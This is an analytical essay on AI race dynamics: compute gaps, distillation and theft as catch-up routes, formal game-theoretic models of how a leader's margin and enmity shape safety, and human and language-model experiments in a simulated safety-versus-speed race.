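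This holds only if leader and follower gain equally from better methods. A leader that keeps its discoveries secret, or raises its spending faster, pulls further ahead. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a follower can catch up completely on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader has little left to gain. In trading or law, where AI systems may compete directly, even a small advantage could be worth a great deal.

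Staff carry knowledge between companies. A researcher who changes jobs knows which of the old employer's experiments failed, and that knowledge can save the new employer months of compute. But staff moves can also widen a gap, because ambitious researchers often want to work for the leader. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the industry, describes key staff leaving Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, while early success helped OpenAI and Anthropic attract talent, customers and investment.

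Releasing a model's weights gives followers more than an idea, because they can download the model and study it or train it further without paying for the original training run. The developer can't take the weights back. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these releases now help American followers as well as Chinese ones.

Distillation lets a follower learn from a stronger model even when that model's parameters are private. The follower sends the model many questions and tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This replaces much of the expensive work of finding good training examples. A follower can only distil a model it can use. Distillation can bring it close to the leader, but copying answers alone is unlikely to produce a better model than the original, so the follower needs its own research to overtake the leader.

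On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique during talks in July.

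Sources disagree on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Anthropic considers distillation very important, and expects Chinese companies to catch up by 2028 unless the United States disrupts it and tightens controls on chips. But Anthropic and the American government both want stricter rules, and Chinese developers have reason to credit their own engineers. Nobody has published a test that separates the effect of distillation from that of published research, so it is safer to treat distillation as one factor among several.

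Theft can give a follower things that distillation can't, including unreleased models and the methods behind them. A thief who copies a model's parameter files gets the result of the whole training run. Parrack warns that frontier laboratories are not on track to defend themselves against a hostile government, and that theft, copied secrets and distillation could together wipe out much or all of the American lead overnight. The compute gap would remain, because the thief would still need chips to run the stolen model and to develop a better one.

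### Companies with many chips and weak models

Meta and SpaceX have had enormous amounts of compute without leading in capability. Mertens and colleagues find that training compute explains 80–90% of the performance of the best models, but the top models in their data differ in training compute by a factor of almost 5,000. The largest American developers differ in total compute by less than a factor of three, and other things can easily matter more than compute over so narrow a range.

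Capability also depends on how efficiently a company uses its compute. Among models from the same company, Mertens and colleagues found that the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much performance from each unit of compute as the least efficient tenth, after allowing for release dates. This exaggerates the differences at the frontier, because the largest efficiency gains were in small models. But even a company three times as efficient as its rival can match it with a third of the training compute.

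The research elasticity further reduces the advantage of having more chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, OpenAI's compute advantage over SpaceX's AI lab at the end of 2025 would have made its research only about 1.7 times as fast, if both had used the same share of their compute for research. Anthropic had about 1.2 times as much compute as Meta, which would have made its research less than 10% faster. Based on compute alone, we would therefore have expected Meta's models to be about as good as Anthropic's.

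*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* blames dysfunction and changes of leadership for Meta's results, and says xAI could not use the data centre it rented to Anthropic. A company that has just bought its chips also lacks the experiments, data and trained staff that the leader has built up over years, so the new compute may take a long time to improve its models. The essay also counted Google as a surprising failure in the spring of 2026, but Google has since led one of the main capability indexes, so a lagging company with plenty of compute can catch up quickly once it uses its chips well.

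### Why Chinese models trail by only months

The same reasoning partly explains why Chinese models lag American ones by so little. American laboratories' compute advantage gives them a smaller advantage in research speed. Even so, if Chinese developers had learned nothing from American ones, they should have been about eleven months behind after two years and further behind after three. Most measures put the lag at three to seven months.

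There is little sign that Chinese developers are unusually efficient. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay, finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi K2 use compute better than American models, and argues that most advances in either country soon spread to the other or are stolen. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, compared with 60 times for Microsoft. Their data end in March 2025, so Chinese companies may have improved since, but leaks are still the more likely explanation for most of the difference.

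If everything a leader discovers reaches a follower within six months, the follower can stay about six months behind for years, provided it has enough compute to use what it learns. But most discoveries spread because leaders publish research, lose staff or sell access to their best models. If a leader automated its research and kept its strongest models for its own use, followers would have less to copy, while each extra chip would become more valuable to the leader. The lag would then start to grow unless followers turned to theft.

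## How the leader's margin sets its level of safety

A lead gives a developer time that it could spend on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model of how much of its lead a developer would use this way. Many later models of AI races extend it.

### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, several companies or countries race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each developer has a capability c between 0 and an upper limit µ (mu), with every value in that range equally likely. Capability means how fast a developer could build the AI if it took no precautions, so it depends on compute, staff and methods as well as the quality of its current models.

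Each developer then chooses its safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, its payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the developer considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0, the developer doesn't mind who wins. At 0.4, it considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it considers the two equally bad.

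The scale is easier to understand in months. Giving up all precautions raises a developer's score by 1. If that would save ten months, a two-month lead equals 0.2 and an eight-month lead equals 0.8.

### How the follower limits the leader

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by some margin. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − margin. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s − margin, and that is also its payoff. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

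s − margin > (1 − e) × s

which is the same as saying that s is greater than the margin divided by e. If the leader takes more precautions than this, the follower will cut its own and overtake. If the leader takes fewer, it runs a risk that it doesn't need to run. So it chooses

leader's safety = margin / enmity

or complete safety if the margin is larger than the enmity.

At an enmity of 1, a leader with a margin of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With a margin of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%. When enmity is lower, the leader chooses a higher safety level at the same margin. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a margin of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one with any margin above 0.5 chooses complete safety. The formula also works for more than two developers, with the margin measured from the second-placed one, though having more developers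 usually means a smaller margin.

In the race between countries, an American lead of three to seven months would be a margin of about 0.25 to 0.58 if complete safety took a year. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would then be between 42% and 75%. But nobody knows how long complete safety would take or how much enmity there is, so we can't use the model to calculate the risk that a real lead implies.

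### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also consider developers who know only their own capability, and developers who know nobody's, including their own. The second case can arise when a developer knows its staff and budget but not how hard the AI will be to build. The table compares the three cases for two developers with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

| What developers know | Winner's safety | Average chance of disaster |
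|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0 |
| Only their own | Half its capability | 1/3 |
| Everyone's | Its margin, up to 1 | 5/12 |

When neither developer knows its own or its rival's capability, each has an even chance of winning. If one cut its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to about 55%, but its AI would have only a 90% chance of being safe. Its chance of winning safely would fall from 50% to 49.4%, so neither developer cuts its safety.

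A developer that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the stronger it is, because a strong developer can expect to win even with them. The more capable of the two developers has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

When developers know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its margin rather than its own capability. Suppose two developers have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. The winner's safety is 0.95 if each knows only its own capability, but falls to 0.1 if they know both. Knowing both can also raise safety when the margin is large. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, the winner's safety rises from 0.6 to 1.

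In this example, the harm outweighs the help because close races are more common than races between two weak developers. Developers who know only their own capability take the biggest risks when both are weak, but both capabilities are below 0.2 in only 1% of races. Developers who know both capabilities take the biggest risks when the two are close, and the capabilities are within 0.2 of each other in 19% of races.

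At low enmity, it can be safer for developers to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. If µ is 1 instead of 2, the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 is 2/3 either way. At an enmity of 0.5, it falls to 5/9 if developers know only their own capability, but to 5/12 if they know everyone's. This is because a developer that knows it leads by more than 0.5 now chooses complete safety, which happens in a quarter of races. A developer that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to do the same, and none has more than 1.

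Knowing nothing is the safest case in this model, but developers can't avoid knowing about their own work. Benchmarks also give them a rough idea of where their rivals stand, though not of what those rivals haven't released. The current race is therefore somewhere between the last two cases in the table.

### When luck also decides the winner

When two developers are level, the formula implies that the leader takes no precautions at all, even if enmity is low. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models are roughly level, but both companies still test their models, so the formula can't be literally true of them.

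One reason for the extreme answer is the assumption that the highest score always wins, even if the difference is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this assumption with a race that involves luck. Their competitors are two countries developing a dangerous military technology, and a country's chance of winning is

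1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. A country whose score is 0.1 higher has a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and a 73% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the original one, in which the higher score always wins.

The next table gives the chance of disaster under these equations when enmity is 1 and both countries know each other's capabilities.

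| Leader's margin | m = 5 | m = 10 | Highest score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 76% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 35% | 20% |

Luck makes a close race safer, because cutting precautions no longer guarantees victory. But it makes a long lead less safe, since the leader still has to worry about losing and a careless follower sometimes wins. A longer lead reduces the risk in every column, but when luck matters a lot, a lead of 0.2 is hardly safer than no lead.

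Luck also changes how information affects safety. For an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, but safer in less decisive races. Countries that know they are evenly matched take many more precautions once cutting them brings little advantage. Countries that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because the weak ones still hope to win by taking risks.

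It is unclear which side of that line AI is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and to rise as the technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and secrecy and spending increased. If developers can reach the most powerful AI by scaling up existing methods, the race is probably quite decisive. The weak results of Meta and SpaceX, despite their many chips, suggest that a lead in compute alone does not decide the race.

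The paper also uses examples from the 1950s to show that information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. The Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. By 1961 the United States had built 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that buildup. In contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 gave public proof of Soviet progress and led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because building more missiles is not the same as taking fewer precautions.

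### What depends on the other assumptions

Developers in the original model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real developers could reach the same result gradually, each cutting its safety a little as the others cut theirs. But developers who can respond to a rival's cuts can also respond to its restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each decide when to stop advancing. When the risk is high enough, each would prefer to stop if the other did, and stopping is easier when each can see the other stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The conclusion that knowledge about rivals raises risk therefore depends heavily on developers having no time to react.

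*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people made choices over several rounds. Those who were ahead tended to choose unsafe development less often, but the effect was weak and the researchers had not planned to test for it.

An enmity of 1 means that the winner takes everything and the loser is as badly off as it would be after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines an agreement that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. If developers valued these donations as much as their own profits, a pledge to donate half would halve the enmity from 1 to 0.5. At a margin of 0.2, the chance of disaster would then fall from 80% to 60%.

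Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, object that the original model doesn't let the harm from a disaster exceed the value of winning. The objection is partly about scale, because a worse disaster makes a rival's victory look better by comparison, which lowers enmity. If the winner takes all and the harm from a disaster is nine times the value of winning, enmity on the original scale is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, and a margin of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. A government that took the risk of extinction seriously should therefore behave much more cautiously than the examples with an enmity of 1 suggest.

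In Roussel and colleagues' own model, two countries choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of disaster if the racer wins. With a winner-takes-all prize and a decisiveness equivalent to an m of 10, evenly matched countries both race if the harm from a disaster is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. A lead of 0.2 lowers the threshold at which the leader pauses regardless of its rival from 8.9 to about 1.4, so here too a leader with a larger margin is more willing to be careful.

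*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that both sides race however large the shared catastrophe is, because it cancels out of each side's decision. This can happen only if each side expects to face much the same risk whether or not it holds back. In the original model, a developer's precautions change the risk, because the winner's safety determines the chance of disaster.

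The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster matters most for the idea that a long lead makes a race safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that in the original model the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, the follower takes no precautions, however far behind it is, and this does no harm only because it never wins. If the follower's experiments are dangerous too, as in Gan's model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful but does not reduce the danger from the follower.

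When the risk depends on the loser's safety as well as the winner's, the leader also has less reason to be cautious, because its own precautions remove only part of the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate the effect when no developer knows its own capability or its rivals'. In the example with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 1/2 if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's.

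The model assumes that safety work only slows a developer down, so its conclusions don't apply to precautions that also improve the product. For other precautions, the time they take matters as much as the length of the lead. If better methods cut the time needed for complete safety from ten months to five, a two-month lead would count as 0.4 in the model instead of 0.2. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%, the same improvement as doubling the lead to four months.

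## Why a close follower may take the greatest risks

A follower can cause a disaster itself as well as limit the leader's precautions. How much risk it accepts depends on how far behind it is. A follower with no realistic chance of winning may stop competing, while one with a small chance may try something the leader would consider too dangerous.

### When a follower gives up

Economists first studied this question in patent races, where firms risk only their own money. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) considered races in which the prize is too small to cover two firms' research costs. They found that a follower stays in such a race only if it has some chance of overtaking the leader and becoming the favourite. If the leader can make sure of staying ahead, even a follower that is only slightly behind should drop out, although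 it could still win by luck if it stayed.

In one example of a patent race, a firm can take one step towards the patent in each period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Each firm knows its rival's past moves but not its current one. Near the end of the race, two firms that are level both take two steps at a time. If one firm is two steps behind, it gives up, and the leader then continues one step at a time.

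A firm that is one step behind is less predictable. Suppose the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 5, a double step costs 20, and the leader has two steps to go. The follower gives up 85% of the time and otherwise takes a double step, and the leader takes a double step a third of the time in case the follower does. Secrecy keeps followers in the race. If firms could see each other's work without delay, the follower would always give up, because the leader could respond before it caught up.

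Two later models describe how effort changes with the gap. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) likewise finds that both firms work harder if the follower catches up. These results suggest that close races are faster, but not that they are more reckless, because the firms in these models choose only how hard to work.

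*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) adds a choice of how much risk to take. Competitors can progress steadily or gamble on a move that might put them far ahead or set them back. Only the competitor in front can win at any moment, so a follower has little to lose by slipping further back. It therefore gambles, however poor the odds, until it is so far behind that it quits. It stays in the race longer when the prize is larger.

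The leader usually prefers steady progress. But when the follower is close to quitting, the leader will also gamble to try to drive it out, provided the gamble is slightly better on average than steady progress. In Liu's model, a failed gamble harms only the competitor who took it.

### The follower that gambles with everyone's safety

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which one country's gamble can cause a disaster for both. The two countries compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, a country has some chance of moving up a level, and it decides whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology.

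A country that deploys the most powerful version it can build has the best chance of winning, but also the greatest chance of causing a disaster. A country at level 2 can instead deploy a level 1 version, which it now understands better. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work, so countries have a reason to wait. Enmity has the same meaning as in the original race model, but is always below 1, so both countries would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

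Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1. Both can deploy a level 1 version, but the leader can do so more safely. If knowledge grows slowly and the leader is already deploying this version, the follower gambles when

enmity × leader's chance of winning per attempt > extra chance of disaster per attempt

The left side is what the follower expects to lose by leaving an attempt to the leader. The right side is how much more likely a disaster is if the follower makes the attempt instead.

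In one of the paper's examples, an attempt has an 11% chance of causing disaster at the limit of a country's knowledge and a 1% chance with a better-understood version. Each country has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level. If each attempt with a level 1 version has a 14% chance of ending the race, through either victory or disaster, the leader has a 13% chance of winning per attempt and the follower has a 3% chance. The follower's extra risk of disaster is 10 percentage points, so it gambles if enmity is above about 0.77.

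The table gives the chance that the race ends in disaster under the model's equations. In the last row, a level 1 version has only an 11.5% chance of ending the race, which leaves the follower almost no chance of winning.

| Enmity | Follower's chance of winning per attempt | Disaster if it stays one level behind at first | Disaster if it starts level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
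| 0.9 | 3% | 41% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 8.1% | 8.1% |

With high enmity and a capable follower, the race is far safer if the follower catches up, because it can then deploy the same version at a 1% risk instead of 11%. In the other two rows, the follower does not gamble while it is behind, so catching up raises the risk slightly because two countries then make attempts instead of one.

The increase can be larger if the leader would otherwise have waited. In another of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, neither country deploys anything while one is ahead, but both deploy cautious versions once the follower catches up. Catching up raises the chance of disaster from 3.7% to 8.7%. At even lower enmity, both countries may wait for level 3, and there is no risk in either case.

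A follower that gambles can also make the leader less careful. The leader may deploy a riskier version of its AI, hoping to win before the follower causes a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues find that a level race can be safer, which seems to conflict with the earlier result that a leader with a small margin takes few precautions. The results differ because, in their model, countries can wait and learn. A country level with its rival has an equal chance of reaching the safe version first, so it has less reason to take a large risk now. If there is no time to learn, the earlier result is the better guide.

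Stafford and colleagues found similar patterns when they removed the perfectly safe level, added more countries, or made disasters harm mainly the country that caused them. But where the model allows several outcomes, they studied the least dangerous one, and real rivals may fail to coordinate on it. Research also costs nothing in the model, so a follower never quits to save money. If followers could quit, the researchers expect that countries would cut the most corners when one is close to giving up.

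*Safety Not Guaranteed* is a November 2022 draft labelled preliminary, and its page on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website lists no journal version.

In the race between countries, China's lag of a few months makes it look more like a capable follower than a discouraged one. Whether it would take large risks to catch up depends on the level of enmity between the rivals. If enmity is high, export controls that leave China slightly further behind could increase the danger, while controls that leave it with no realistic chance could reduce it. A government can't easily tell in advance which effect its controls will have.

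Stafford and colleagues caution against focusing mainly on changing the size of the gap. In their model, lowering enmity never raises the risk, so they suggest building trust between rivals or giving both sides reasons not to deploy. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a trade in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

### How safety advances can backfire

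Making a technology safer can encourage people to use more dangerous versions of it, an effect called risk compensation. In the example with an enmity of 0.3, suppose deploying the most powerful version a country can build has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. Both countries hold back, so the chance that the race ends in disaster is only 3.7%.

Suppose safety research cuts the risk per attempt from 25% to 15%. Both countries deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to 16%. Even if research cut the risk per attempt to 6%, the overall chance would be about 6.4%, still higher than before the research began.

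Safety research backfires here only because the countries were holding back out of fear. When enmity is higher, they are more likely to be deploying their most powerful versions already, in which case making those versions safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially. Another option is to make a less powerful version safer, so that countries choose it instead.

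AI companies already release many of their strongest models, so safety research on those models is unlikely to backfire in this way. The concern applies more to models that companies hold back, such as the one whose release OpenAI cancelled in September. A modest safety improvement could lead a company to release such a model while much of the danger remained.

### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes a test of how people behave in a simple AI race. The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

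The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. Players also earned small amounts in each round, and an unsafe choice always paid more than a safe one. The winner then risked losing everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who tied split the prize and faced the same kind of risk, but a player who finished behind faced none.

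These rules make some risk attractive even at the highest maximum. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses safe, a player who makes a single unsafe choice wins the prize with only a 10% chance of losing it.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general taste for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time at both risk levels. Their taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, didn't predict their choices in the game.

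The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people do respond to large differences in risk, but the groups also differed in nationality. About 69% of the people in that group were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. When the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

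The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers designed after their registered predictions failed. They ran two full regressions, one of which controlled for each player's first choice. When both players had just chosen safe, being one step ahead lowered a player's chance of choosing unsafe, for example from 50% to about 43% or 44%. This effect was statistically significant in the regression that controlled for first choice (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113).

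The effect also depended on the player's previous choice. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead. In simpler regressions that averaged over these situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices, but the association was not statistically significant.

Unsafe choices put players ahead in the experiment, so people who are inclined to take risks tend to become leaders. This could hide a real tendency for followers to gamble. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to start ahead or behind. Until someone does so, the experiment provides only weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

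The opponent's last move was a stronger predictor. Suppose a player had just chosen safe and had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe next if the opponent had also chosen safe. If the opponent had chosen unsafe instead, that chance would be about 65%. The association was significant in both full regressions (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002), but it was much weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in another regression that allowed for lasting differences between pairs. Some pairs may have settled into unsafe play together, so this is not firm evidence that each unsafe move provoked the next.

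### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested AI language models in the same game. The table shows how often each model chose the unsafe option in the first five rounds, compared with people in the original experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
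| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but people differed much more from one another than copies of most models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its races.

The effect of falling behind also differed between models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. When the researchers told it to act like an executive who enjoys risk, it chose the unsafe option more often as a leader (63%) than in last place (50%). Without such instructions, GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about 85% of the time, whatever its position.

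Instructions had a much larger effect than position. Changing the description of the executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used AI agents to make competitive decisions could therefore change the agents' behaviour a great deal by rewording their instructions.

A model can also choose a valid move without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. They didn't give the seven models in the table the same full test, so those models' choices may not reflect a considered strategy either.

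### From players to companies

Experiments like these can show whether a proposed motive affects behaviour when everyone has the same rules and information. If people respond to a rival's unsafe move even for a £2 prize, it is reasonable to look for similar responses among companies. But we can't use the percentages to estimate how often a company would cut its safety testing, because companies have boards, regulators, employees who may object, and reputations to protect, and they usually can't see how much risk a rival has taken.

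The game also leaves out most of what matters in the model by Stafford and colleagues. Its players can't cause a disaster that harms their rival, wait for a safer version of the technology, or save money by giving up. A player who expects to lose has no reason to choose the safe option, since only winners and tied players face a setback. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a follower would endanger itself and everyone else for a small chance of victory.

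If Stafford and colleagues are right, followers would gamble most when they still had a fair chance of winning and losing carried a heavy penalty, and would gamble less after catching up. Researchers could test this directly by adding a disaster that harms all players, letting players learn over time, and varying the follower's chance of winning and the penalty for losing.

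## The number of developers and the split of compute between speed and safety

Most of the models discussed so far describe a race between two rivals, but at least five large American companies are racing. Each must keep deciding how much of its compute to devote to safety, and that choice depends partly on how many developers are competing and how much compute each has.

### One pool of resources, more firms

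*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), while putting more into safety lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

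A simple mathematical model of a hypothetical race gives the same pattern. Each firm chooses what share of its resources to spend on speed, and if it wins, the chance of disaster equals that share. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth −1 to every firm, and future payoffs lose 5% of their value a year. The firms together have either a small pool of resources or one ten times as large. If they spent all of the small pool on speed, AGI would arrive at a rate of 10% a year.

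| Firms sharing the pool | Average firm's payoff from AGI | Chance of disaster, small pool | Chance of disaster, large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 21% | 12% |
| 2 | Positive | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | Zero | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | Negative | 26% | 27% |

Three firms is the critical market size in this example. Each firm has a one-in-three chance of winning and a 75% chance that its victory would be safe, so its expected gain is 0.25, which equals its expected loss from a disaster. With four firms, the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, and all of them would be better off if AGI never arrived. They race anyway because, as Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win.

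The effect of extra resources also reverses at the critical size. When every firm has more resources, AGI arrives sooner. Below the critical size, an earlier arrival benefits the average firm even if a rival wins, so the firm has less need to hurry and spends a larger share on safety. Above it, an earlier arrival hurts the firm unless it wins, so it spends a larger share on speed.

Limiting every developer's compute could therefore make a race between two companies more dangerous and a race between ten safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. But nobody knows the critical size for AI. In the invented race, it falls from 3 firms to 2.5 if a disaster is twice as bad. A three-firm race would then be above the critical size, where more compute makes a race more dangerous.

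Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of developers. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and the loosest restrictions determine the risk for everyone. Competition still creates the danger, but two players can be more reckless than five. With many rivals, a slightly more powerful product is less likely to decide who wins, but the extra risk to the player's own survival is just as large.

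Under Polborn's formula, a race is most dangerous with two players only if the most reckless player values winning no more than avoiding a catastrophe. If it values winning three times as much as avoiding one, three players are more dangerous than two. The model also has no fixed pool of resources to divide, since restrictions have no downside except lost power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result is the better guide where developers compete for the same chips and staff.

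### Two reasons to go too fast

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes two reasons why competing developers move faster than they would if they decided together. One is that arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning commercial leadership. The other is that each developer considers only the part of the danger it adds that falls on itself.

The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each spend 50% of their compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. With this split, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures are scenario inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not estimates. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers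 choose to spend 50% on capability research. We therefore can't use the model to predict how fast developers will race, but we can use it to work out what would have to drive them to race at the assumed speed.

Slowing down helps in this model because it leaves more time for safety research before each new capability arrives. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. Developers keep slowing down until one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by less than a minimum that Gan calls a hurdle.

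Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, delay costs the developers only the wait for their profits, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. A developer acting alone faces a much higher hurdle:

racing hurdle = N × (r + κ × π × (N − 1) / N)

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly loss from waiting. κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan uses a κ of 7.5% and a π of 0.5. With three developers, each loses 0.25% from waiting a month and 2.5% from being less likely to win. Because a developer counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds, the reduction in hazard has to be three times the combined loss, or about 8.3%.

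The table shows what happens under Gan's equations when one or both of these forces are removed.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
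| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If developers already count all the danger from their own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the ignored danger multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight relative to the danger.

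The common rule keeps risk low by almost stopping capability research for years. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. If only one of the three developers adopted the rule's research share, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall only to 57%.

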